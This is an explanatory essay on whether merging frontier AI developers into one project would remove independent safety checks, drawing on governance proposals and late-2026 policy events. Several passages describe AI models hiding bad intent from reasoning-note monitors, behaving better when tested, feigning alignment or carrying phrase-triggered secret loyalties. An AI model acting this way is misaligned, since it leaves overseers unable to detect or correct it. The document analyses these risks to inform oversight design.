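# Independent checks and shared mistakes if frontier AI were consolidated in one project

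## What consolidation would mean and which checks exist now

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, consolidation means bringing all frontier AI development in a country or alliance into one project under one leadership. A frontier developer is an organization that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. At the end of 2026, the frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which compete with one another and are not state-owned. Most proposals to merge such companies would put a government in charge of the merged project.

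Supporters of a merger want to pool the scarce specialists in alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it. They also want to stop several companies from each paying for the same capability work, the research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more. Critics answer that a single project would leave nobody outside it with the skill and standing to notice its mistakes. How serious that worry is depends on who checks whom now and how much they can see.

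The companies at the frontier change, so any list of companies to merge will go out of date. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 "neolabs", research companies founded over a two-year period, many by researchers who had left the established firms. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35 percent of them had a commercial product. Outsiders can hardly tell how close a company is to the frontier when it has released nothing. A merger in the United States would also not include Chinese developers, so "one project" in this debate usually means one per country or alliance.

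### Forms of consolidation

Four arrangements would each count as consolidation:

- **A state-owned project.** The government owns the laboratories and the models, and the researchers work for it.
- **A public-private partnership.** The government pays, sets the security rules and has a say over what the project trains, while the companies keep their staff and some of the ownership.
- **A compulsory merger.** A law combines the developers into one company, which may stay in private hands.
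- **One favored company.** The government lets a single developer train frontier models and bars the rest, though they might still sell smaller or older ones.

The form of consolidation matters for oversight. In a state-owned project, government inspectors would be inspecting their own employer. If the government instead favored one private company, it would remain separate from that company, but its policy would depend on the company's success. The companies barred from frontier development would still employ experts who could read and criticize the favored company's work, but those experts would have less and less recent experience training frontier models. A partnership that included some developers and left the others free to continue would not be consolidation.

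Nationalization differs from consolidation, though commentators often confuse the two. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes "hard" nationalization, where the government owns the companies outright, from a "soft" kind that works through equity stakes or profit-sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own 50 percent of the large AI companies. This need not consolidate them, since they could keep competing as before. Conversely, a compulsory merger into one private firm would be consolidation without public ownership.

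Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies, but he counts smaller steps as nationalization: subsidies, dependence on government contracts, allocation of computing power, and vetoes on national-security grounds. He writes that nationalization, defined this broadly, has already begun. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. Kalash wants any such stake to be passive and held in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, because a state may become less willing to investigate a company it partly owns. This conflict of interest would be much larger in a project the state owned entirely.

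Other proposals would increase public control of AI without a merger. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* uses the Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent. The US government set up this public power body after Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid for a federal dam and factories. A similar approach to AI would mean a larger public role in computing capacity, electricity and data, and in models for sensitive fields such as code-breaking. Kim also mentions golden shares, which would leave the number of developers unchanged but let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk.

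### The checks that exist while developers are separate

An independent check is a review by people who can see the evidence, do not answer to the people they review, and can get their findings acted on. Five kinds of check exist today, and none fully meets all three conditions.

Different safety approaches are the least formal of the five checks. A team with different assumptions can find faults that a developer's own tests weren't designed to detect. Singh mentions Conjecture, a startup that has investigated systems with deliberately limited capabilities and reasoning that people can follow, and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit that wants safety guarantees people can analyze before deployment. These research programs are evidence that people are trying different approaches, but not that those approaches work on a frontier model.

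Rival developers can see whatever a competitor sells or publishes, and can test its models more skillfully than almost any other customer. They also have a commercial motive to find flaws. But they normally cannot see the competitor's training data, internal test results or unreleased models.

External evaluators are organizations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety practices. They see what the developer agrees to show them, which can be brief access to a model before release or, for an evaluator embedded in the company, nearly the access an employee has. Academics mostly work with published papers, public products and models that anyone can download. They usually see less than evaluators but can speak more freely.

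Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, can examine models that developers hand over before release, and can draw on secret knowledge of threats that private testers lack. It is less clear whether they have the power to act on what they find. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin treats proper funding for the American institute as something Congress still has to win in budget negotiations, and expects the institute to become the home of US AI regulation only later.

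Staff see the most because they can watch training runs, read internal test results and hear the arguments over whether to release a model. But they answer to the people they would be criticizing, at least until they leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about the danger of increasingly powerful systems. His case complicates the arguments both for and against a merger. He could speak partly because he was free to leave, and critics of a merger want to keep that kind of check. But Singh reports that Coxon also thinks competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first, and that he called for more coordination among companies and governments, which is close to the supporters' initial argument for a merger.

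Employees who stay can also make their doubts public. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reporter Madison Mills found in November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, confirmed some of the reporting and disclosed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which outsiders could not have learned by testing a product.

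Even so, companies keep a good deal hidden. The questions Wiblin wants Congress to put to company staff under oath include which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training now, how much computing power those models take, and whether any company has withheld safety test results because they were so embarrassing. If getting these answers requires sworn testimony, rivals, evaluators and academics are working without some fairly basic facts.

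### Correlated error

Adding more checkers helps only to the extent that they miss different things. Suppose a publisher hires two proofreaders who both learned to spell from a dictionary that printed "accommodate" with one *m*. Each will sometimes skip a line when tired, but they will seldom skip the same line, so the second reader can catch errors the first one missed. Both will miss the misspelled "accommodate" every time, and so would ten more readers who had used the same dictionary.

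Correlated error is the tendency of two people, teams or systems to be wrong in the same cases more often than they would be by chance. Separate AI developers may make the same mistakes because they share training methods and research papers, or because staff move between companies. For example, two of the best-known neolabs have founders who held senior positions at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence, had been OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mira Murati, who founded Thinking Machines Lab, had been its chief technology officer. They may have brought many of OpenAI's assumptions with them.

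Conversely, one project could employ two teams and deliberately have them learn from different dictionaries. The number of developers is therefore a poor measure of how many independent checks a country has, although it is easy to count and both sides tend to use it.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No merger has happened, and nothing the US government has announced this autumn would cause one. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people across all kinds of mental work. The recommendation stops short of consolidation, because funding such a program would not by itself close the private ones. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are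 leading AI policy astray.

Early in 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had long seemed to him that AGI might be better as a government project. He added, as Futurism reported, that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". He was speaking during a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department that had set off talk of nationalization across the industry. His remark is weak evidence that OpenAI would welcome a government takeover. Casey Newton, a host of the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, thought Altman opposed one, at least for now.

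The administration has gone the other way and left safety with the individual companies. On September 29 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces. That sentence takes separate developers for granted. Each company promised four layers of control:

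- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members to whom the internal teams and the outside auditors report.

The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the deal as "police yourselves".

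The external auditor is the accord's most interesting promise, but it only partly meets the definition of an independent check. *US AI accord*, in Business Standard, points out that the accord creates no common auditor appointed by the government and sets no single method of testing. Each company can apparently choose its own reviewer, who reports to a committee of that company's board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and settle on standards and best practices. Good standards would improve practice at all six companies, but a gap in those standards could leave them all with the same gap, even without a merger.

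On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Financial Express reports in *Who is Jay Clayton?* that it will not operate as a research laboratory. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the proper role of the federal government.

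*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. Its 120-day deadline is therefore February 12, 2027, although the charter allows an extension. Members did not take up any new laws or rules at the meeting, but they agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the vice chairs, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, is to build a system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches and other incidents. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the force would leave the management of risk chiefly to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The reporting system could still give the government better information about incidents if companies report them candidly.

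The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's job as coordinating law enforcement on AI, with an emphasis on foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse the technology. The task force does not mainly target flaws in developers' safety work.

The companies now want tighter rules. According to Ya Libnan, Amodei suggested on November 30 that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. He also suggested that the government have the power to block training or releases. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for requiring developers to prove their safeguards before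 each new threshold. Neither proposal involves a merger. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and startups cannot. Those costs could reduce the number of developers even if no law required a merger, so Sacks's objection deserves attention even from people who want the rules.

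Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says that a handful of "oligarchs" cannot be trusted with it. He complains that most people cannot see inside the laboratories and can only wonder whether the companies are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud. Public ownership would fix this lack of checks only if someone outside the new owner could inspect its work, and a secret state project might be harder to inspect than a company is now.

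Thierer rejects nationalization in every form. He argues that markets are a process for discovering which ideas work, and that under government ownership officials would have to pick the firms and technical solutions in advance. He prefers broad taxes or generally applicable regulation. His argument is mainly about innovation and competition, and it applies to safety only if rival companies also discover better safety methods or each other's failures. Whether they do is an empirical question that a general argument for markets cannot settle.

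Congress could add checks next year. According to Wiblin, the November elections gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and he sees signs of broad bipartisan support for protecting AI whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress. Both are still only possible bills. The president would probably veto a stronger law, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives.

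## The case for one project: pooled specialists and no duplicated capability work

Supporters of a merger start by pointing out that few researchers know how to do alignment work on frontier models, and that those few are spread across competing companies. Researchers at each company can examine the internals of its own models (the numbers inside the network and the activity they produce as the model runs) and search the training records to find out when a behavior first appeared. They can't do either with a rival's model.

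Suppose researchers at one company discover that their model behaves better when it detects a test, and researchers at a second company notice the same thing in theirs. The second group can't compare the two training histories, so it may spend months investigating something the first group already understands. In a merged project they would all work on the same model, normally the best one available, and could examine everything about it.

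Supporters also expect a merger to free computing power. If five developers each had 100 units of it and spent 60 training their next model, they would have 200 left in total for everything else. If they merged and trained one model of the same size, the run would take 60 of their 500 units and leave 440. Staff who had been building four near-copies of the same system could also move to safety work, though someone who is good at making models more capable won't necessarily be good at finding what is wrong with them.

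These savings depend on what the project does next. If its leaders trained a model that needed five times as much computing power, the run would take 300 units and leave 200, the same amount the separate companies had left between them. A merger allows more safety research only if the leaders resist using the pooled computers to speed up AI development, and the best-known proposals differ a good deal on whether they should hold back.

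### What the main proposals would pool

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily and a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site. He wanted the West to bring together its best scientists and use every AI chip it could find. But he wanted them to build AGI quickly and stay ahead of China, so much of the pooled computing power would probably go into capability work. The benefit to safety would come from the lead over China. A merged project could "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, whereas separate Western companies would have to agree to slow down together.

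Pooling is a minor theme for Aschenbrenner. He mainly argues that private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a democratic government should command systems with this much military power. He thinks security alone is close to a sufficient reason for a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also argues from espionage, asserting that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Aschenbrenner describes his central claim as a forecast, and he is not confident that a government would run the project well.

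*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) comes closer to the pooling argument. It proposes one international facility where the world's leading experts would design safe systems, while a global ban stopped everyone else from training models above a set amount of computation. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) calls the same facility "the world's unified AGI safety project". The researchers would start with the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4 in 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to more powerful systems only once they had that proof. Without it, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. Under this rule, the project's leaders could not spend the savings on a bigger model straight away, as they could in Aschenbrenner's version.

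Hausenloy and colleagues nevertheless concede that a variety of approaches and research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a centralized effort. They suggest, as an alternative, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but admit that this would sacrifice some security and control. Their concession is somewhat credible because they want a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI and so have no obvious motive to exaggerate the benefits of variety.

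In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership of the US government, allied democracies and the leading companies that would pool money and materials as much as people. The Netherlands and several East Asian countries would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada would contribute AI researchers, and countries with cheap electricity would supply power. He estimated that if past trends continued, a frontier training run could cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and the computers needed for it would cost roughly ten times as much. The partnership would exist partly to pay for runs of that size, so it too would put much of what it pooled into larger models.

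Belfield's safety argument resembles Aschenbrenner's. The allies would have a clear lead over any other project, so they could take the time to test a system properly before using it. He would not ban private development. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, and if that went well, chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to it first, or eventually only to it. Companies could then join or train smaller models. On safety, Belfield ranks the allied partnership above a purely national project and puts private companies last, but he also ranks the partnership last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and he says he is contributing to the debate without settling it.

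Avoiding duplicated safety research plays little part in these proposals, though it sounds like the most practical reason for a merger. Aschenbrenner does not raise it, and Belfield's case for sharing costs is about chips and data centers. Companies that hide their work from one another probably repeat some of it, but an outsider would struggle to measure how much. Some of the repetition is also useful, because a team has better grounds for believing its result when a second team gets the same one from a different model.

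Strict security could undo some of the pooling. Hausenloy and colleagues would divide the scientists in their proposed project into compartments, so a researcher might not see what colleagues in the same building had found. Belfield notes that many government facilities employ only citizens, or even only people born in the country, and he expects security at that level to hurt recruitment and slow research. If the project turned away foreigners, it could start with fewer specialists than the companies employ now.

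### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

An AI developer, rather than a government, could start a merger. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety. It promised that if another "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

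If OpenAI kept this promise, its researchers and computers would support one leading project when the work was most dangerous. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause among the arrangements meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. But OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help, and a company under commercial pressure could easily judge that a rival fell short. Unless the other developers also stepped aside, OpenAI's withdrawal would remove one competitor but leave more than one project.

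It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still holds. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, which OpenAI published in April. He wrote that the company expected that it would sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Two months later, however, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact. Altman also promised to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few", which is hard to reconcile with putting all frontier development under one leadership.

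### One standard and one decision to halt

Separate companies can set their own safety rules, and Aschenbrenner expects that at least some of them will neglect safety to win. A single project would have one standard for testing and release. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, count the central power to impose safeguards as an advantage of a US national project. The benefit depends on how strict the standard is, since a lax one would apply to every frontier model in the country.

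Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, also argue that one project might be easier to halt. They write that slowing or halting development within the United States "might be simplified" because fewer developers would have to coordinate. If five companies are considering a halt, each has to trust the other four to stop, and one refusal might lead the rest to resume, whereas a merged project could stop on a single decision.

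However, they would prefer an international agreement to halt frontier development. They consider a national project too dangerous because it would rush to build powerful systems and might provoke China into an arms race. They place the risk of losing control of AI under a national project in their highest category, even though halting would be easier, and they give the same rating to lightly regulated private companies.

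The leaders of a single project may choose not to pause even if they could do so easily. Aschenbrenner imagines them looking at ambiguous safety measurements and wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. Merging American companies would not remove that pressure. It would also end partial pauses by individual companies, such as Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model. Rivals can keep training during such a pause, but the company doesn't need the agreement of a project leader who wants to continue.

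Some proposals therefore give people outside the project's management the power to halt its work. Miotti describes an emergency system in which government monitors watch for danger, raise an alarm and order developers to stop training or withdraw a model. Regulators would hold regular drills and time the shutdowns. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes putting the data centers in several member countries, with kill switches available to the leaders of all the founding members. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could make most ordinary decisions alone, but the other founding members could also shut the computers down.

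The Forethought note argues that even a temporary monopoly would give the project room to slow down, and that being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. One reason is that far more labor should be available for safety once AI systems can do the research themselves, so extra time then would be worth more than extra time now. If this is right, today's shortage of human specialists is a weaker reason to merge than the chance to pause later. Its author has since become more hesitant about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

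AI development could be halted without a merger. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* favors an international organization that would coordinate the leading developers and could slow them down when necessary. The developers would remain separate, so the organization would still have to get all of them to comply.

In online debates about AI risk, some supporters of a single project also compare building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, where some balls are safe systems and others are fatal ones. If one fatal draw is enough to cause a catastrophe, having fewer projects reduces the risk, provided that the merged project is at least as careful as the separate ones would have been.

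### The reply about lost checks

When critics worry that a merger would remove rivals and outsiders who can catch mistakes, supporters can reply that commercial secrecy already keeps these people away from most of the work that matters. Aschenbrenner observes that companies now withhold key algorithms that they would have published a couple of years earlier. Hausenloy and colleagues call the present arrangement "closed-door", with a small group of companies knowing far more than anyone else. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI already expected to publish less research because of safety and security concerns, although it also expected sharing safety research to become more important.

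Belfield argues that frontier models cost so much that only four or five large companies and their partners could compete in 2024, so full consolidation would take the field "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He still counts this as a loss, because a single project might settle on one approach to training and discourage alternatives that competing companies would have tried.

Competitors do not audit one another's training runs, so a supporter of a single project could argue that a merger would improve inspection, because researchers from formerly rival companies would see the same evidence. But they would also answer to the same leadership as the colleagues whose work they were questioning, so their reviews would not be independent.

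The reply is less convincing about staff who leave. Commercial secrecy has gaps, so Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and warn the public. Under Hausenloy and colleagues' plan, scientists would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would keep them from similar work elsewhere. A scientist in Coxon's position could still resign, but would have much less freedom to explain why.

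Aschenbrenner would rely on public institutions instead. He argues that courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for centuries, while AI companies' special governance structures failed the first time they were tested. He suggests having the Senate confirm the project's key officials. These restraints are designed to prevent abuses of power, and they would matter a great deal in a project this powerful, but a judge or a senator is unlikely to notice that a safety test measured the wrong thing.

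## The case against: three kinds of check that a merger removes

A judge or senator who can't tell that a safety test measured the wrong thing has to rely on someone who can. At present that might be a team at another company that tried a different method, a competitor looking for weaknesses, or an academic who repeated the test. Critics of a merger argue that it would remove all three. These losses are separate, because a merged project that published every result would still have one leadership choosing its methods, and two rival projects could both work in complete secrecy.

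### One leadership choosing the safety approach

Suppose a developer reads the notes that its models write while working through a problem, and treats a model as safe if the notes show no sign of bad intent. A model that has learned to keep such intentions out of its notes would pass this check just as a safe model would. A second developer, which examines the activity inside its own model instead, might find hidden intentions there and publish the result, giving the first developer a reason to doubt its clean record. If the two had merged and their leaders had settled on reading the notes, nobody would have a comparable model checked in a different way.

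The project's leaders could fund both methods, but they would also decide how much computing power each team got, whom to promote, and which result to believe when the teams disagreed. If a team's findings implied that the project had wasted two years, that team would have to ask for money from the leaders responsible.

In online debates, some critics cite nuclear fusion as a precedent. They say that supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnets, won most of the government funding for about half a century, and that better designs may have gone undiscovered as a result. Others reply that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, and that the field centralized because the problem was hard. The dispute is difficult to settle because nobody built a working machine that would show a better design was missed. It would be just as difficult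 to tell whether an abandoned approach to AI safety would have worked.

A competitor's approach is most useful when a failure is hard to see. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo divides alignment failures into those that lead a system to stop people noticing and fixing them and those that do not. A single project would probably discover many of the failures that a system does not hide by using its own models. It would have much more trouble with a system that was hiding something. A competitor's method might help in that case, provided the system could not fool it too.

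### No rival with both the skill and the motive to look

Competition can push companies to neglect safety, but Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that it can also improve safety. Competing developers, they write, have reasons to scrutinize one another's systems and to publish technical safety work so that they look more responsible than their rivals. Companies may also build safer systems, to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference.

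Rival developers are unusual in having both the skill and the commercial motive to look for faults in each other's models. Customers want to know about dangerous faults but usually lack the expertise to find them, and a developer's own engineers may hesitate to embarrass their managers. A rival's motive weakens, though, when its own model has the same fault, because exposing it invites questions about that model too.

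Companies that publish safety research to look responsible probably choose flattering results. But once a company has published a way of testing models, other people can use it on that company's products. A merged project would have one less reason to publish, because it would have no domestic competitor to outshine, though it might still do so to reassure Congress or the public.

Davidson and Hadshar are particularly worried about secret loyalties. An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its users while secretly serving a particular person or group. For example, it might do honest work for thousands of officials but withhold information that could damage whoever ordered the loyalty. Davidson and Hadshar think a single project could probably install such a loyalty more easily without anyone finding out, because fewer independent people would have the technical expertise to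 expose it.

A rival might not find a hidden loyalty either. Without the training data, it could only test the finished model, and a model whose loyalty took effect only after a secret phrase could pass millions of ordinary tests. But rivals employ people whom a government or court could ask to inspect a suspicious model. After a merger, nearly everyone with recent experience of training such models would work for the organization under suspicion.

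Competing companies also have a financial reason to put their models in outsiders' hands. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers have only a few months after a broad release before competition reduces their profit margins, so every week of delay hurts them. A single project would not face this pressure. It could keep its best system for its own use and sell an older one, leaving outsiders to test a model that no longer mattered much.

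### How Davidson and Hadshar weigh the whole question

Despite these arguments, Davidson and Hadshar call it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. Lost safety checks are a smaller part of their case, so critics concerned only with missed technical faults are citing a conclusion based largely on other reasons. Davidson and Hadshar published the piece as a rough research note and asked for feedback.

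They do not expect a merger to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much, because they think regulation could restrain the worst competition among Western companies and a merger might prompt China to speed up. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. They accept that someone with a higher estimate might tolerate more concentrated power in exchange for a safer project. But a higher estimate would also make it more important to keep people who can spot misalignment, so it doesn't straightforwardly favor a merger.

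A single project could be designed with checks and balances, but Davidson and Hadshar think its leaders could abandon them more easily, since such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". If the leaders abolished an internal review, no competitor would take their customers. This seems right, but competition protects only the safety work that customers, investors or regulators notice. A company that quietly cancelled an obscure line of alignment research might lose nothing, and might even gain on its rivals.

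The effect of a merger also depends on what would happen without one. Sam Altman recently described three possible outcomes to OpenAI's staff, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relays reporting by The Information. An international body might inspect all frontier developers, the main laboratories might channel their work through one international consortium, or a company with self-improving AI might become powerful enough to shut out everyone else. He reportedly favored the first and called the last terrible. The last would remove the checks that rivals provide, without anyone having approved a merger. Davidson and Hadshar take this possibility seriously but think governments could prevent it, for instance by requiring the leading developer to sell cheap access to models close to its best.

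### Outsiders who cannot test the claims

Kokotajlo expects the developers of an AGI to keep it secret for some months while they use it to automate their own research. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for aligning the system and checking whether it was aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss.

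Kokotajlo gives examples of the concerns and proposals that might reach these leaders. Some researchers might suspect that a system that behaves well is only pretending. A team might propose retraining it so that people can monitor its thinking, which would take a lot of time and money and produce a less powerful system. The leaders would have strong reasons to believe that the present system was fine. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, when physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere and did calculations before concluding that it would not. He expects disputes over AGI to be equally serious, but to involve fewer calculations and more speculation.

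Leaders would hesitate to bring in outsiders who might correct them. Kokotajlo predicts that the White House would see each additional expert as a possible leak and so would admit few or none. The project's managers would also fear a public backlash, faster competition from rivals, and an order to stop. He thinks they would most likely end up with a misaligned system that they believe is aligned, though he says he is not confident in this forecast of how people would behave under pressure.

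He used to think openness was the more dangerous course. He believed that announcing progress would intensify the race, and that the winner might neglect safety or use AGI to seize power. He changed his mind partly because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. China would probably learn what was happening anyway, just as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while Congress did not. He had also hoped that well-meaning developers would get to AGI first and use it responsibly, but he now thinks even they would be tempted to abuse their power.

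His remedies stop well short of letting anyone download the models. He wants company heads to declare that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. He also suggests commitments or regulations under which:

- a developer whose models had reached a set score on certain tests would publish the best results of its internal models from then on;
- at least ten thousand outside researchers could use every model still in use inside the company, under heavy monitoring, to look for faults and do alignment research;
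- the developer would publish and update a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that its systems are acceptably safe, and invite public comment;
- employees could criticize the safety case in public without first getting approval.

Kokotajlo estimates that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety cases and the models. He doesn't show how he got this range, but it is plausible as a count of people. If "a few dozen" means 40, ten thousand researchers would be 250 times as many. But most of them would work on the problem part-time, and questioning a model is much less informative than seeing how the company trained it. The same few leaders would still make the decisions, as Kokotajlo admits, though they would hear from a wider range of people first.

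Readers of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* raised two practical objections in the comments. The first was misuse, to which the reply was that automatic filters could monitor for it. A commenter agreed that monitoring could work well, especially if each researcher had a small allowance and people audited about one conversation in a thousand. The second was that so much disclosure would help competing American companies by pointing them toward the right research and helping them raise money. This objection is harder to answer as long as such competitors exist.

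### Whether a merger would bring more secrecy

Kokotajlo's argument is about secrecy, and private companies can keep secrets without merging. He guessed in 2025, while several companies were competing, that a company typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after first having it. *Model access for third-parties* (2026) describes a wider gap. In late June, the public could not buy access to the most powerful internal models, and almost none of the outside safety organizations that the post lists could use them either.

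Both companies and the government had restricted access to models while developers were separate. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly, and the public version, Fable 5, had safeguards that Mythos 5 lacked. Then on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access* reports that the government later cleared about 100 American companies to use Mythos. Leicht's *Cut Off* had already described companies restricting releases on their own and the government becoming interested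 in making this a general rule.

A merger could still make matters worse. Fear of espionage, which motivates proposals such as *America's Superintelligence Project*, would give a national project's leaders a reason to admit fewer outsiders. Whistleblowers might also get less sympathy. Kokotajlo expects developers to bring the president in early, so that when an employee later raises the alarm, the president's first thought is that the employee is a traitor. In a government project, the president would be involved from the start.

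Evaluators would also lose the option of going to another developer. In comments on *Model access for third-parties*, researchers noted that OpenAI had let the evaluator METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, while Apollo, another evaluator, had no access to Fable without strict filters on AI research. Outsiders whom one company turns away can at least study a similar model elsewhere, but if a merged project refused them, they would have no other American frontier model to study.

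On the other hand, a merger would remove one of the motives for secrecy that Kokotajlo lists. A project with no American competitors could show its safety evidence to thousands of researchers without helping a domestic rival catch up, which would answer the harder of the two objections to his remedies. Foreign spies and misuse would still be reasons for secrecy, and the project's leaders might still fear being shut down. If the government favored one private company and left it free to sell its models, outsiders might see about as much as they do now. They would probably see far less of a state-owned project on a secure site, and Kokotajlo's warning applies most strongly to that kind of project.

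## The case for one project with independent checks built in

A merged project, even a secret one, could employ people to look for its mistakes and give some of them the power to stop training. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, works out what this would take if the US government put AGI development under its direct control. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and takes no position on whether centralizing is likely or wise.

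People who disagree about a merger can still agree that its design matters. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar write that the gap between good and bad versions of a project matters much more than the number of projects. A reader commented under the note that the design may also be easier to influence than the decision to centralize, because the president and a few advisers would probably make that decision, then leave the details to officials with more time to hear arguments.

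### The seven features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes:

- rules for passing information upward, under which technical teams report test results at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a capability on a list of dangerous ones;
- pause rules, which set the level of risk at which training must stop and let both junior staff and the president stop it;
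- a board of technical experts with the power to forbid the project to train or use a model;
- an internal audit body, and a separate team that estimates risk;
- a division that tracks China's progress and plans for crises such as the theft of a model or an attempted coup by people inside the project;
- a research program on verifying treaties that limit AI, for example through controls built into chips;
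- a plan for automated research, with limits on the authority of AI systems and on how far they may speed up the project's own work.

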